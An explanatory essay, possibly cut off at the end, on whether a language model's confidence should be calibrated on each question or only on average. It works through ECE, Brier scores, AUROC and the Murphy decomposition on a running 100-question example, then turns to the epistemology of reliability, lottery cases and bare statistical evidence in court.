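# Must a Model's Confidence Be Calibrated on Each Question, or Only on Average?

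## What is the difference between being calibrated on average and on each question?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the classic example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now tested the same way. A model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1. The model may state it in words, or researchers may derive it from the model's internal computations or from repeated answers to the same question. People use this number to decide whether to trust a particular answer, but calibration usually describes many answers together. Long before language models, statisticians and philosophers were arguing about whether a good record over many cases supports any definite conclusion about a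 single one.

### Calibration on average

Under the standard definition, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated on average if 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. These percentages depend on the collection of questions over which they are computed. For this reason, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is a property of a confidence rule (any procedure that turns a question and an answer into a number) together with a collection of questions, not of the rule alone. They point out that if we keep only the questions that a perfectly calibrated model answers wrongly, every confidence above zero is too high on that smaller collection.

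Whether models look overconfident or underconfident can depend on which tasks one counts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results on LifeEval, estimation tasks in which an answer counts as right if it falls within a set number of years of the truth. With the narrowest margin, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2% and were right less often than that. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time.

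Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Fifty are easy, and the model always gets them right. The other fifty are hard, and it gets them right 40% of the time, for a total of 70 right answers. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 70%, it is perfectly calibrated on average, because 70% of the answers at its only confidence level are right. But its confidence is 30 points too low on the easy questions and 30 points too high on the hard ones.

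A different rule could give 100% to the easy questions and 40% to the hard ones, and it would also be perfectly calibrated. So would a rule with access to the answer key that gave 100% to the 70 right answers and 0% to the 30 wrong ones. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes more generally that a model that outputs the true probability in each case and a model that always outputs the overall average both satisfy the definition. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of models' confidence before and after they reason, pairs calibration error with a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different chances of rain for the same day, say 60% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that each figure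 averages over a different set of days. Similarly, a hard question can get 70% from one calibrated rule, which averages over all 100 questions, and 40% from another, which averages over the 50 hard ones.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) treats predictions as calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. One hundred confidences of 70% add up to 70, which is the number of right answers, but they don't show which answers are right. Matching the sum is a weaker test than the definition above, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that gave 40% to every easy answer and 100% to every hard one would also reach a total of 70, and the error would show up only if each confidence level were checked separately.

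### Four things that "calibrated per question" can mean

If the collection contains only one question, Höltgen's sum has a single term on each side. The confidence must then equal the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Höltgen notes that a lone prediction can therefore be calibrated only at or near 0 or 1. Anyone who wants a weaker requirement for each question must say what the confidence should match instead, and the literature contains at least four candidates.

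One way to judge calibration on each question is to compare the model's confidence with whether its answer is right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this response calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, and they prove that the ideal confidence is then always 0 or 1. Nobody could meet that ideal on every question without already knowing the answers. In the example, the rule would have to perfectly separate the 20 hard questions that the model got right from the 30 that it got wrong. The ideal does no harm as a target for scoring, but it is hopeless as a standard of good conduct, because a weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain violates it whether or not it rains.

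A weaker requirement is that the model's confidence equal the probability that its answer is right, given the question's features, such as its subject or apparent difficulty. If we know only that a question is hard, that probability is 40%. Gopalan and Hu define the ideal predictor this way, as the average outcome among cases with the same features, and point out that we can observe only the outcomes, never the predictor's values.

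The values also depend on which features are chosen. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. Sam can be compared with people of the same age and sex, then with those who also share his smoking habits, then his diet and exercise. Each added feature can change the estimate and leaves fewer people to count, until no one else matches Sam. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) observe that a prediction can be read as a frequency when descriptions are coarse enough to sort people into a few types, but not when every description is unique. The same problem arises with questions, because their full wording is usually unique.

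If we keep refining the description, the milder demand becomes the impossible one again. A description that includes the question's full wording, the model's exact program, and any random numbers the program draws as it writes determines both what the model will answer and whether that answer is right, because the right answer to a factual question is already fixed. The probability of being right given that description is therefore 0 or 1, and matching it again requires the answer key.

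Dawid meets the same problem in a coin toss, where enough knowledge of the molecules in the thumb, the coin and the air might make the result predictable (quantum effects aside). He is inclined to call this a category error, because nobody who asks for a probability wants a description that deep. He suggests that the probability might settle at some intermediate level of detail, but he admits that this proposal is vague and sees little evidence that it happens in ordinary cases like Sam's. Outcomes cannot decide the matter either. According to Dwork and colleagues, they do not even reveal whether the underlying probabilities are all 0 and 1 or lie somewhere between. In the hard half of the example, 20 right answers out of 50 fit a model that has a 40% chance on each question just as well as they fit one that is certain to get 20 right and the other 30 wrong.

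Unlike with Sam, one can repeat the case with a language model. Most models choose their words partly at random, so one can ask the same question many times and measure the fraction of right answers, which is the model's success rate on that question. Yang and colleagues propose this rate as a separate target for confidence and call it capability calibration. The ideal confidence can then be a fraction such as 0.4. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar target called question-conditioned calibration. The model estimates its chance of being right before it answers, and it is scored on how close that estimate is to its accuracy over repeated samples.

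This gives the single question its own frequency, but other frequencies could be used instead. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit an examination in Statistics. His risk of failing could be taken as his failure rate across all his examinations, the other students' failure rate in Statistics, or his own failure rate over unlimited resits of Statistics, and these rates will typically differ. A model's success rate on a question corresponds to Karl's rate over the resits.

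A model can also have a high success rate on a question without any evidence for its answer. Suppose that a model picks option C whenever it has no evidence. On a question whose right option happens to be C, it succeeds every time, so a confidence of 100% would match its success rate. The remaining sense of calibration per question excludes this case, because it requires confidence to match what the evidence supports. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay on language models, uses the word in this sense: the force of an assertion should match the system's evidence for it. Its example is a system that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. The assertion is unjustified even if the package does arrive on Tuesday.

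Matta and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model's credence in an answer and how often the model produces that answer when sampled. Credence here means the degree of belief that an ideally coherent reasoner would hold in the model's place. Samples vary because the model makes random choices as it writes. Researchers usually leave unstated the extra assumption that this variation reflects uncertainty about the world. Most people probably want a model's confidence to measure evidential support, which is also the hardest of the four to check because no count of outcomes measures it directly.

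### From the average to the single question

Calibration can also be required on groups of questions, which is stricter than requiring it on average but weaker than requiring it on each question. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) ranks these requirements by strength. The paper deals with forecasts of numerical quantities, where calibration requires, for instance, that the true value fall below the predicted median half the time, but the same ranking applies to right and wrong answers.

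Calibration on average is the weakest requirement. Group calibration is stronger, since it must hold within each of a set of groups named in advance, such as easy and hard questions. It is useful because, as Gopalan and Hu explain, a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the general population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. When the list of groups is large and the groups may overlap, the requirement is called multicalibration. A still stronger requirement is calibration on every group above a minimum size, including groups nobody named in advance. The strongest is calibration on every question.

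The reliability of a single prediction is generally impossible to measure. *Local calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds an intermediate test that compares each prediction with the average reliability of similar predictions.

The running example shows how the requirements differ. In the table, "probability" means the success rate on a question, and the minimum group size is 20.

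| Demand | 70% on every question | 100% on easy, 40% on hard; each hard question has a 40% success rate | 100% on easy, 40% on hard; 20 hard questions always right, 30 always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two named groups, easy and hard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every group of at least 20 questions | No | Yes | No |
| Every question | No | Yes | No |

The last two columns have identical confidences, and one pass through the questions could produce identical results in both. They differ only in what would happen if someone asked the questions again. The verdicts also depend on which sense of probability is used. If the confidences were judged against the right and wrong answers from a single pass, the middle column would fail the two strongest demands as well, because the 20 hard questions answered correctly would form a group with 40% confidence and 100%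 accuracy.

Dawid describes a similar series of increasingly strict tests for a weather forecaster. In the strictest, the examiner may choose days using any information the forecaster had, such as all Tuesdays that followed two days of rain. Over an endless sequence of days, any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass every such test must converge. But a forecaster could typically change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so even this test does not determine the right forecast for tomorrow.

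### The counterpart in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers ask a similar question about whether a person who believes a usually reliable source has knowledge each time the source is right. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, makes a belief's justification depend on how often the kind of process that produced it yields true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague, but it can be below 100% and must be well above 50%. This condition applies to an average, so a belief can meet it and still be false. Most philosophers hold that knowledge takes more than a true and justified belief. Some therefore apply a condition to the single case, called safety, which requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. According to the same encyclopedia,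 Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combines a method's reliability across its many uses with its reliability in the situation at hand. Someone who accepts the model's true answer to a hard question relies on a source that is right 70% of the time overall, but if its success rate on that question is 40%, that person could very easily have formed a false belief.

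## What do the standard calibration scores measure, and what does pooling hide?

The standard calibration scores all use two inputs for each question, the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. Most benchmarks already supply both, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but they found no calibration scores in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5. Some scores pool answers into groups before comparing confidence with outcomes, while others make the comparison one question at a time.

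### Computing the scores

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual steps for the pooled scores. This method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, or bins, commonly 10, 15 or 20, and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. It then computes each bin's average confidence, c, and its accuracy, a, which is the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots a against c. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a reader can't tell whether a wide gap between a and c comes from three answers or three thousand.

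Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share n/N of all N answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |a − c|

Root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE) gives large gaps more weight, because it squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMSCE = √[ sum over bins of (n/N) × (a − c)² ]

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap |a − c| in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst gap matters more than the average one.

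In the example of 100 questions, the model gets all 50 easy ones right and 20 of the 50 hard ones. Suppose it gives 90% confidence on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones. The gap is 10 points in the easy bin and 20 points in the hard bin, so the ECE is 0.15, the RMSCE is 0.16 and the maximum error is 0.20. For the 50 hard answers, all three scores use only the average confidence and the accuracy.

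The Brier score needs no bins. For each question, take the difference between the confidence p and the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it, and average the squares over all questions:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over questions of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the model's success rate on a question is r, a confidence of p gives an average score of (p − r)² + r(1 − r), which is smallest when p equals r. The score is therefore best on average when confidence matches the success rate on each question. But the r(1 − r) term remains even when the match is perfect. If the success rate is 40%, a confidence of 40% scores 0.36 when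 the answer is right and 0.16 when it is wrong, so the score on one question is a poor guide to how good the confidence was.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. To compute it, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, record the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at or above each confidence threshold. They then plot the first share against the second and take the area under the curve. AUROC depends only on the order of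 the confidences, so a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps its AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

The table gives the scores of four confidence rules on the 100 questions.

| Confidence rule | ECE | RMSCE | Maximum error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% on easy, 40% on hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
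| 90% on easy, 60% on hard | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.86 |
| 40% on easy, 100% on hard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

### Splitting the Brier score

The first two rules have the same calibration error and very different Brier scores. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that accounts for the difference, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of it. Let A be the overall accuracy, and let a now be the accuracy among the n answers that share a confidence p. Then

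Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

where

calibration = sum over confidence levels of (n/N) × (a − p)²

resolution = sum over confidence levels of (n/N) × (a − A)²

uncertainty = A × (1 − A).

The calibration term, which forecasters call reliability, is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how much the accuracy at each confidence level differs from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and is largest when the model is right half the time.

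In the example, overall accuracy A is 0.7, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every rule. The constant 70% rule has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. The rule that gives 100% to easy questions and 40% to hard ones also has no calibration error, but its accuracy on each group differs from A by 0.3. Its resolution is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, which lowers its Brier score to 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

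Siegert also shows that the calibration and resolution terms are each a difference between two Brier scores. The rule that gives confidences of 90% and 60% has a score of 0.145. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level gives 100% and 40%, and lowers the score to 0.12. The calibration term is the difference, 0.025. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy gives a score of 0.21, and the resolution term is the difference between 0.21 and 0.12, which is 0.09.

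The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. The last rule in the table has its confidences backwards, yet its resolution is also 0.09, because resolution depends on which answers share a confidence, not on what that confidence is. Someone who noticed the pattern could swap the two numbers and lower the score from 0.48 to 0.12. No such correction helps the constant rule, because replacing 70% with another number would still give every answer the same confidence.

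Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, describe the missing resolution as a loss of information. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance, so a score of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated. They divide the Brier score into a calibration term, a grouping term and an irreducible remainder. The grouping term is the average squared distance between the true probability given a case's features and the average probability of all cases with the same score. In the example, every true probability is 0.4 away from the average, so the grouping term is 0.4² = 0.16. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the same quantity grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that such a loss can remain even when scores are calibrated within groups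 of equal scores.

If difficulty is the only feature we can see, a constant confidence of 70% on the 100 questions has a calibration term of zero, a grouping term of 0.09 and a remainder of 0.12. The rule with two confidence levels eliminates the 0.09 grouping term.

The split is less trustworthy on small samples. If every answer had its own confidence value, replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy would turn it into a 0 or a 1. The score after correction would then be zero, and any rule would appear to have the greatest possible resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that, on a finite sample, the calculation generally gives too optimistic an estimate of the score recalibration could achieve. Sorting the confidences into wider bins avoids the extreme case, but Siegert notes that Murphy's three terms then don't add up exactly to the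 original Brier score.

### Good scores from uninformative confidence

Anyone can give a model a perfect ECE by turning it into the constant rule. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating classifiers, points out that this only requires replacing the confidence in every top answer with the model's overall accuracy. Matta and colleagues show that RMSCE has the same weakness, because all the answers then land in one bin. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made the related objection that scoring people by their calibration rewards hedging.

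Something close to this happens in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training a small added layer to output a model's confidence. Both reached similarly low ECE in most cases, but with few labelled examples one had clearly worse AUROC. The paper attributes this to the method having learned little more than to keep confidence near the average accuracy. It also found that when confidence was rescaled with a single setting, called a temperature, the chosen values were mostly between 5 and 10. Those values lower confidence on all questions alike, which reduces ECE by moving overall confidence closer to overall accuracy.

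Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the model gives 69% to every easy question and 71% to every hard one. With five bins, both confidences fall in the bin from 60% to 80%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, a boundary at 70% separates the easy questions from the hard ones. The model is 31 points underconfident on the easy questions and 31 points overconfident on the hard ones, so the ECE is 0.31. The Brier score is about 0.216 in both cases, slightly worse than the constant rule's.

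Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that this can happen with any set of bins. For a model whose confidence varies continuously, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the error. They tested an image classifier, recalibrated by a standard method, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its calibration error appeared to be around 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

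Finer bins hold fewer answers each, which makes their measured accuracy noisier. Suppose every answer in a bin has 70% confidence and a 70% chance of being right. With 100 answers in the bin, chance alone moves the accuracy about 4 points away from 70% on average. With 10 answers the average gap is about 11 points, and with one answer it is 42. ECE adds up these gaps regardless of direction, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. With one answer per bin, a model could score zero only by meeting an impossible standard, with a confidence of 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that each sample size has a number of bins that minimises the bias, and that this number grows with the sample. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its bin count and sample size.

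Rounding reduces the problem for confidence stated in words. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the confidences that non-reasoning chat models stated on the LifeEval estimation tasks were multiples of 5%. If all of them were, there would be only 21 possible values, and each could have its own bin. Confidence read from a model's internals isn't rounded this way.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a limit that applies to every estimator of a squared version of ECE, including those that don't use bins. If a model can output any value in some interval around c, every estimator has an average error of about c(1 − c)/2 or more on some populations of cases, however large the sample. At c = 0.5, that is 0.125. Because almost no two answers share exactly the same confidence, the accuracy at one value has to be estimated from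 answers at nearby values. That works only if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, which the data cannot confirm.

Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error (outcome minus confidence) by its neighbour's error, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the products average zero. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring errors both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared error it approximates, and it comes close unless the miscalibration varies erratically between nearby confidence values. It doesn't require choosing bins, but it still pools each answer with its neighbours.

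High accuracy can make a model look well calibrated too. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 97 out of 100 right has an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.03. That Brier score looks much better than the 0.12 of the rule that separates easy from hard questions, yet the model gave 100% confidence to all three of its wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. Wang and colleagues mention this weakness of ECE. The Brier score shares it because accuracy this high leaves little base-rate uncertainty to penalise.

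The scores also change when the mix of questions changes, even if the model's confidence on each kind of question stays the same. Suppose 90 of the 100 questions are easy and 10 are hard, with the same success rates as before, so the model gets 94 right. The constant 70% is now badly calibrated, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.24, but its Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.114. The rule that gives 100% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones keeps an ECE of zero because it is calibrated within each group, but its Brier score improves from 0.12 to 0.024 because there are fewer hard questions.

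A model can rank higher on calibration scores just because it is more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). At a constant confidence of 90%, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while one that is right 80% of the time has 0.10 and 0.17. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger lead on ECE (the correlation was −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better).

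To control for accuracy, they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, typically about 78% of them. They also tried reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy, and having both models judge the same candidate answers. They report 265 cases in which the model that first looked better calibrated looked worse after one of these adjustments. A low ECE may still correctly describe one model's calibration on one set of questions, but it is weak evidence that the model judges its own answers better than a less accurate model does.

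### Why a test of confidence has to pool something

Defenders of pooled scores can reply that a frequency needs more than one case. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes the ideal as the probability of each outcome given everything known about the case, and says that this is generally unattainable for statistical, computational and philosophical reasons. Without it, one reasons from a group that includes the case. Of the many ways to choose that group, calibration uses the simplest, which is to take all the cases with the same prediction. On this view, pooling is not a defect peculiar to ECE, because any test that compares 70% with a frequency has to count over something, such as the questions in a bin, neighbouring answers, or repeated answers to one question.

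I would rather have a pooled test than none, and most of the failures above show up when several scores appear together.

A constant confidence can have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to read the two scores together. Uniformly inflating a calibrated model's confidence raises its ECE but leaves its AUROC unchanged. *CALIBER* adds the Brier score to these two.

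Two rules can match on two of the scores and still differ on the third. For example, a rule might give 100% to right answers and 0% to wrong ones, except for six right answers that get 0% and six wrong answers that get 100%. On the 100 questions, its Brier score is 0.12 and its AUROC is 0.86, the same as for the rule that gives 100% and 40%. Only the ECE differs. It is 0.12 for the first rule, which is sometimes completely wrong, and 0 for the second, which expresses uncertainty on every hard question.

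Even the full set of scores describes the questions only as a collection. The AUROC of 0.86 comes entirely from the difference in confidence between easy and hard questions. Among the 50 hard questions, every answer has a confidence of 40%, so the AUROC is 0.5. Scoring the hard questions separately would reveal this, but only if someone had already thought to group them.

The Brier score is also an average, although it scores each question first. It cannot distinguish the two models compared earlier, one with a 40% success rate on every hard question and one that always gets the same 20 right and the other 30 wrong. If the first model happens to get 20 hard questions right, a single pass through the questions gives both models an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.86. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's terms, the 0.12 is irreducible for the first model and entirely grouping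 loss for the second.

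## Does a true answer count as knowledge because its source is usually right?

Someone who accepts a true answer from a source with good calibration scores may still not know it. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who meet that definition and still seem not to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* retells one of his cases. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but his evidence has nothing to do with why it is true.

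### Reliability in general and in the case at hand

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) considered the idea that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. His counterexample was Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson cannot be wrong, because a mathematical truth cannot be false, but he is not justified. He would be right every time he repeated his blunder on this theorem, so a perfect success rate on one question is not enough to justify an answer to it.

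Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief, which led him to process reliabilism. Guesswork and wishful thinking often produce false beliefs, while perception and memory mostly produce true ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inference must meet an extra condition. The reasoning must be reliable when it starts from truths, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified, so careful reasoning from a guess does not justify the conclusion.

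In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour holds that this belief is not justified, even though Norman's clairvoyance is reliable. Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs by mental lists of good and bad processes, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list. This explains why people judge Norman harshly, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers without knowing anything about its record is in much the same position as Norman.

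Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, illustrates a further problem about knowledge. Henry is driving through the countryside and pointing out objects to his son. He sees a barn in full view and correctly says "That's a barn". Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not seen one yet, but he would have taken any of them for a barn. Goldman expects most of us to withdraw the claim that Henry knows the object is a barn.

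Henry's eyesight and evidence haven't changed, but his eyesight would be a less reliable way to identify barns nearby. Suppose that over his whole life 99% of the things he calls barns are barns, but that this district has 19 facades for every real barn. His reliability is then 99% over his lifetime and 5% in this district. Philosophers call the first figure global reliability and the second local reliability, although many define local reliability by what would happen in similar situations rather than by a count.

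Goldman's own condition in 1976 was local. A person knows something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which their belief is false. For example, Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy. Goldman left open what makes an alternative relevant. He asked, for instance, whether Henry's knowledge would be at risk if the only facades stood in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there.

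Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both global and local reliability, and the cases of Henry and Nelson show why. If global reliability were enough, Henry would count as knowing, because his eyesight is generally good. Nelson would count as knowing if local reliability were enough, because there is no situation in which his theorem is false. Henry's case is less settled than Goldman assumed. Ernest Sosa grants Henry a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge, because Henry got the right answer by using a real skill.

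### One ticket in a million

Suppose Ann holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but she has not seen the result. She believes from the odds alone that her ticket lost, and it did. If a million people each held one ticket and reasoned as she does, 999,999 of them would be right. Even so, many philosophers deny that Ann knows her ticket lost.

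In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that a true answer doesn't count as knowledge just because its source is usually right. He imagines that someone tears up your lottery ticket because the odds are against it. He suggests that you would be appalled and would protest that they didn't know it had lost. You would have no such complaint if they had first checked the result in a respected newspaper.

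More reliability would not help Ann, who would be in the same position in a lottery with a billion tickets. People also grant knowledge on much weaker records. If a newspaper misprints one football score in 10,000, most of us would still say that a reader who sees the correct score knows it, although such readers are wrong a hundred times as often as people who reason like Ann. So no minimum level of reliability could count the reader as knowing without also counting Ann. Counting only local cases doesn't help either, because every other ticket holder is in exactly her situation.

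### Sensitivity, safety and normic support

Fred Dretske in 1971 and Robert Nozick in 1981 considered what the person would have believed if the belief had been false. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it in that case. Ann's belief is insensitive, because she would have reasoned from the same odds even if her ticket had won. The newspaper reader's belief is sensitive, because the paper would have printed a different score if the game had ended differently.

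Sensitivity also rules out beliefs that most people would call knowledge. In an example of Sosa's, someone drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon reach the basement. If the bag had snagged on the way, they would still have believed this. Saul Kripke found a stranger consequence by changing the barn case. Suppose that the local builders cannot make red facades, and that the real barn Henry sees is red. If no barn had stood there, Henry might have seen a facade of another colour and believed it was a barn, but he would not have believed it was a red barn. By the sensitivity test, Henry therefore knows that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

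Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Pritchard replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. The belief about the rubbish bag is safe if the bag could not easily have snagged. Ann's belief that her ticket lost is unsafe, according to Pritchard, because the ticket would have won if a few balls in the lottery machine had fallen slightly differently. People who read the result in a newspaper could not so easily be wrong, because newspapers take care when printing results.

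The difficulty is how many nearby errors safety allows. If it allows none, one careless typesetter could deprive the newspaper reader of knowledge. If it allows a few, Ann's belief counts as safe, because it would be false in only one case in a million. Pritchard replies that safety depends on how little would have to change for the belief to be false, not on how often such changes occur. He gives the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails each time. He argues that parachutists carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen. But a reserve also makes failure rarer. If each parachute independently fails once in 100 jumps, both fail together once in 10,000. The example therefore gives little reason to think that people care about near misses as well as probability. The lottery is better evidence, because Ann's chance of error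 is already tiny.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh (2004) argue that safety is too strict as well. In their example, someone drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The person beside them has just won a lottery, and would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass if the ticket had lost. The belief could very easily have been false, but Neta and Rohrbaugh judge that the drinker knows. In mathematics, safety is too lenient, because Nelson's theorem could not have been false, so his belief in it counts as safe however he formed it. Defenders of safety usually answer by including other beliefs that Nelson might have formed by the same method, many of which would be false. They then have to say which method he used, and that leads to the generality problem, the difficulty of choosing one description of a process from the many that fit it.

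Martin Smith proposes an alternative called normic support. Evidence normically supports a belief if having that evidence when the belief is false would need more explanation than having it when the belief is true. If the newspaper has printed the wrong score, something has gone wrong, such as a software fault or a tired editor. If Ann's ticket has won, nothing has gone wrong, because some ticket had to win. This is true however many tickets there are, so normic support fits the verdict on the lottery better than any minimum frequency does. Smith offers normic support as a condition on justification, so in his view Ann is not even justified in believing outright that she lost. Goldman's theory appears to imply that she is justified, because her reasoning is almost always right.

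Normic support can justify believing something that is probably false. If evidence normically supports each of 1,000 newspaper reports, it also supports the claim that all 1,000 are true. But if each report has a 99.9% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Normic support also doesn't distinguish Henry from an ordinary driver, because a facade in place of a barn would call for explanation wherever he was. A theory of knowledge that uses normic support would need another condition to exclude Henry's belief from counting as knowledge.

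The table compares the three conditions on the main cases.

| True belief | Common verdict | Sensitive? | Safe? | Normic support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ticket lost, judged from the odds | Not knowledge | No | No | No |
| The football score, read in a newspaper | Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rubbish bag will reach the basement | Knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Henry's barn among the facades | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
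| The water is pure, beside the would-be poisoner | Knowledge, for Neta and Rohrbaugh | No | No | Yes |

### Bare statistics in court

Courts face a version of the lottery problem. In the standard example, a bus injures a pedestrian at night, and nobody can tell which company ran it. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. Most people, lawyers included, are reluctant to hold Blue Bus liable on that figure alone, even though it seems to meet the civil standard in common-law countries, which normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. They are much less reluctant if an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time testifies that the bus was blue.

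The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1945. A bus had forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. The court held that the mathematical chances might somewhat favour her claim, but that this was not enough.

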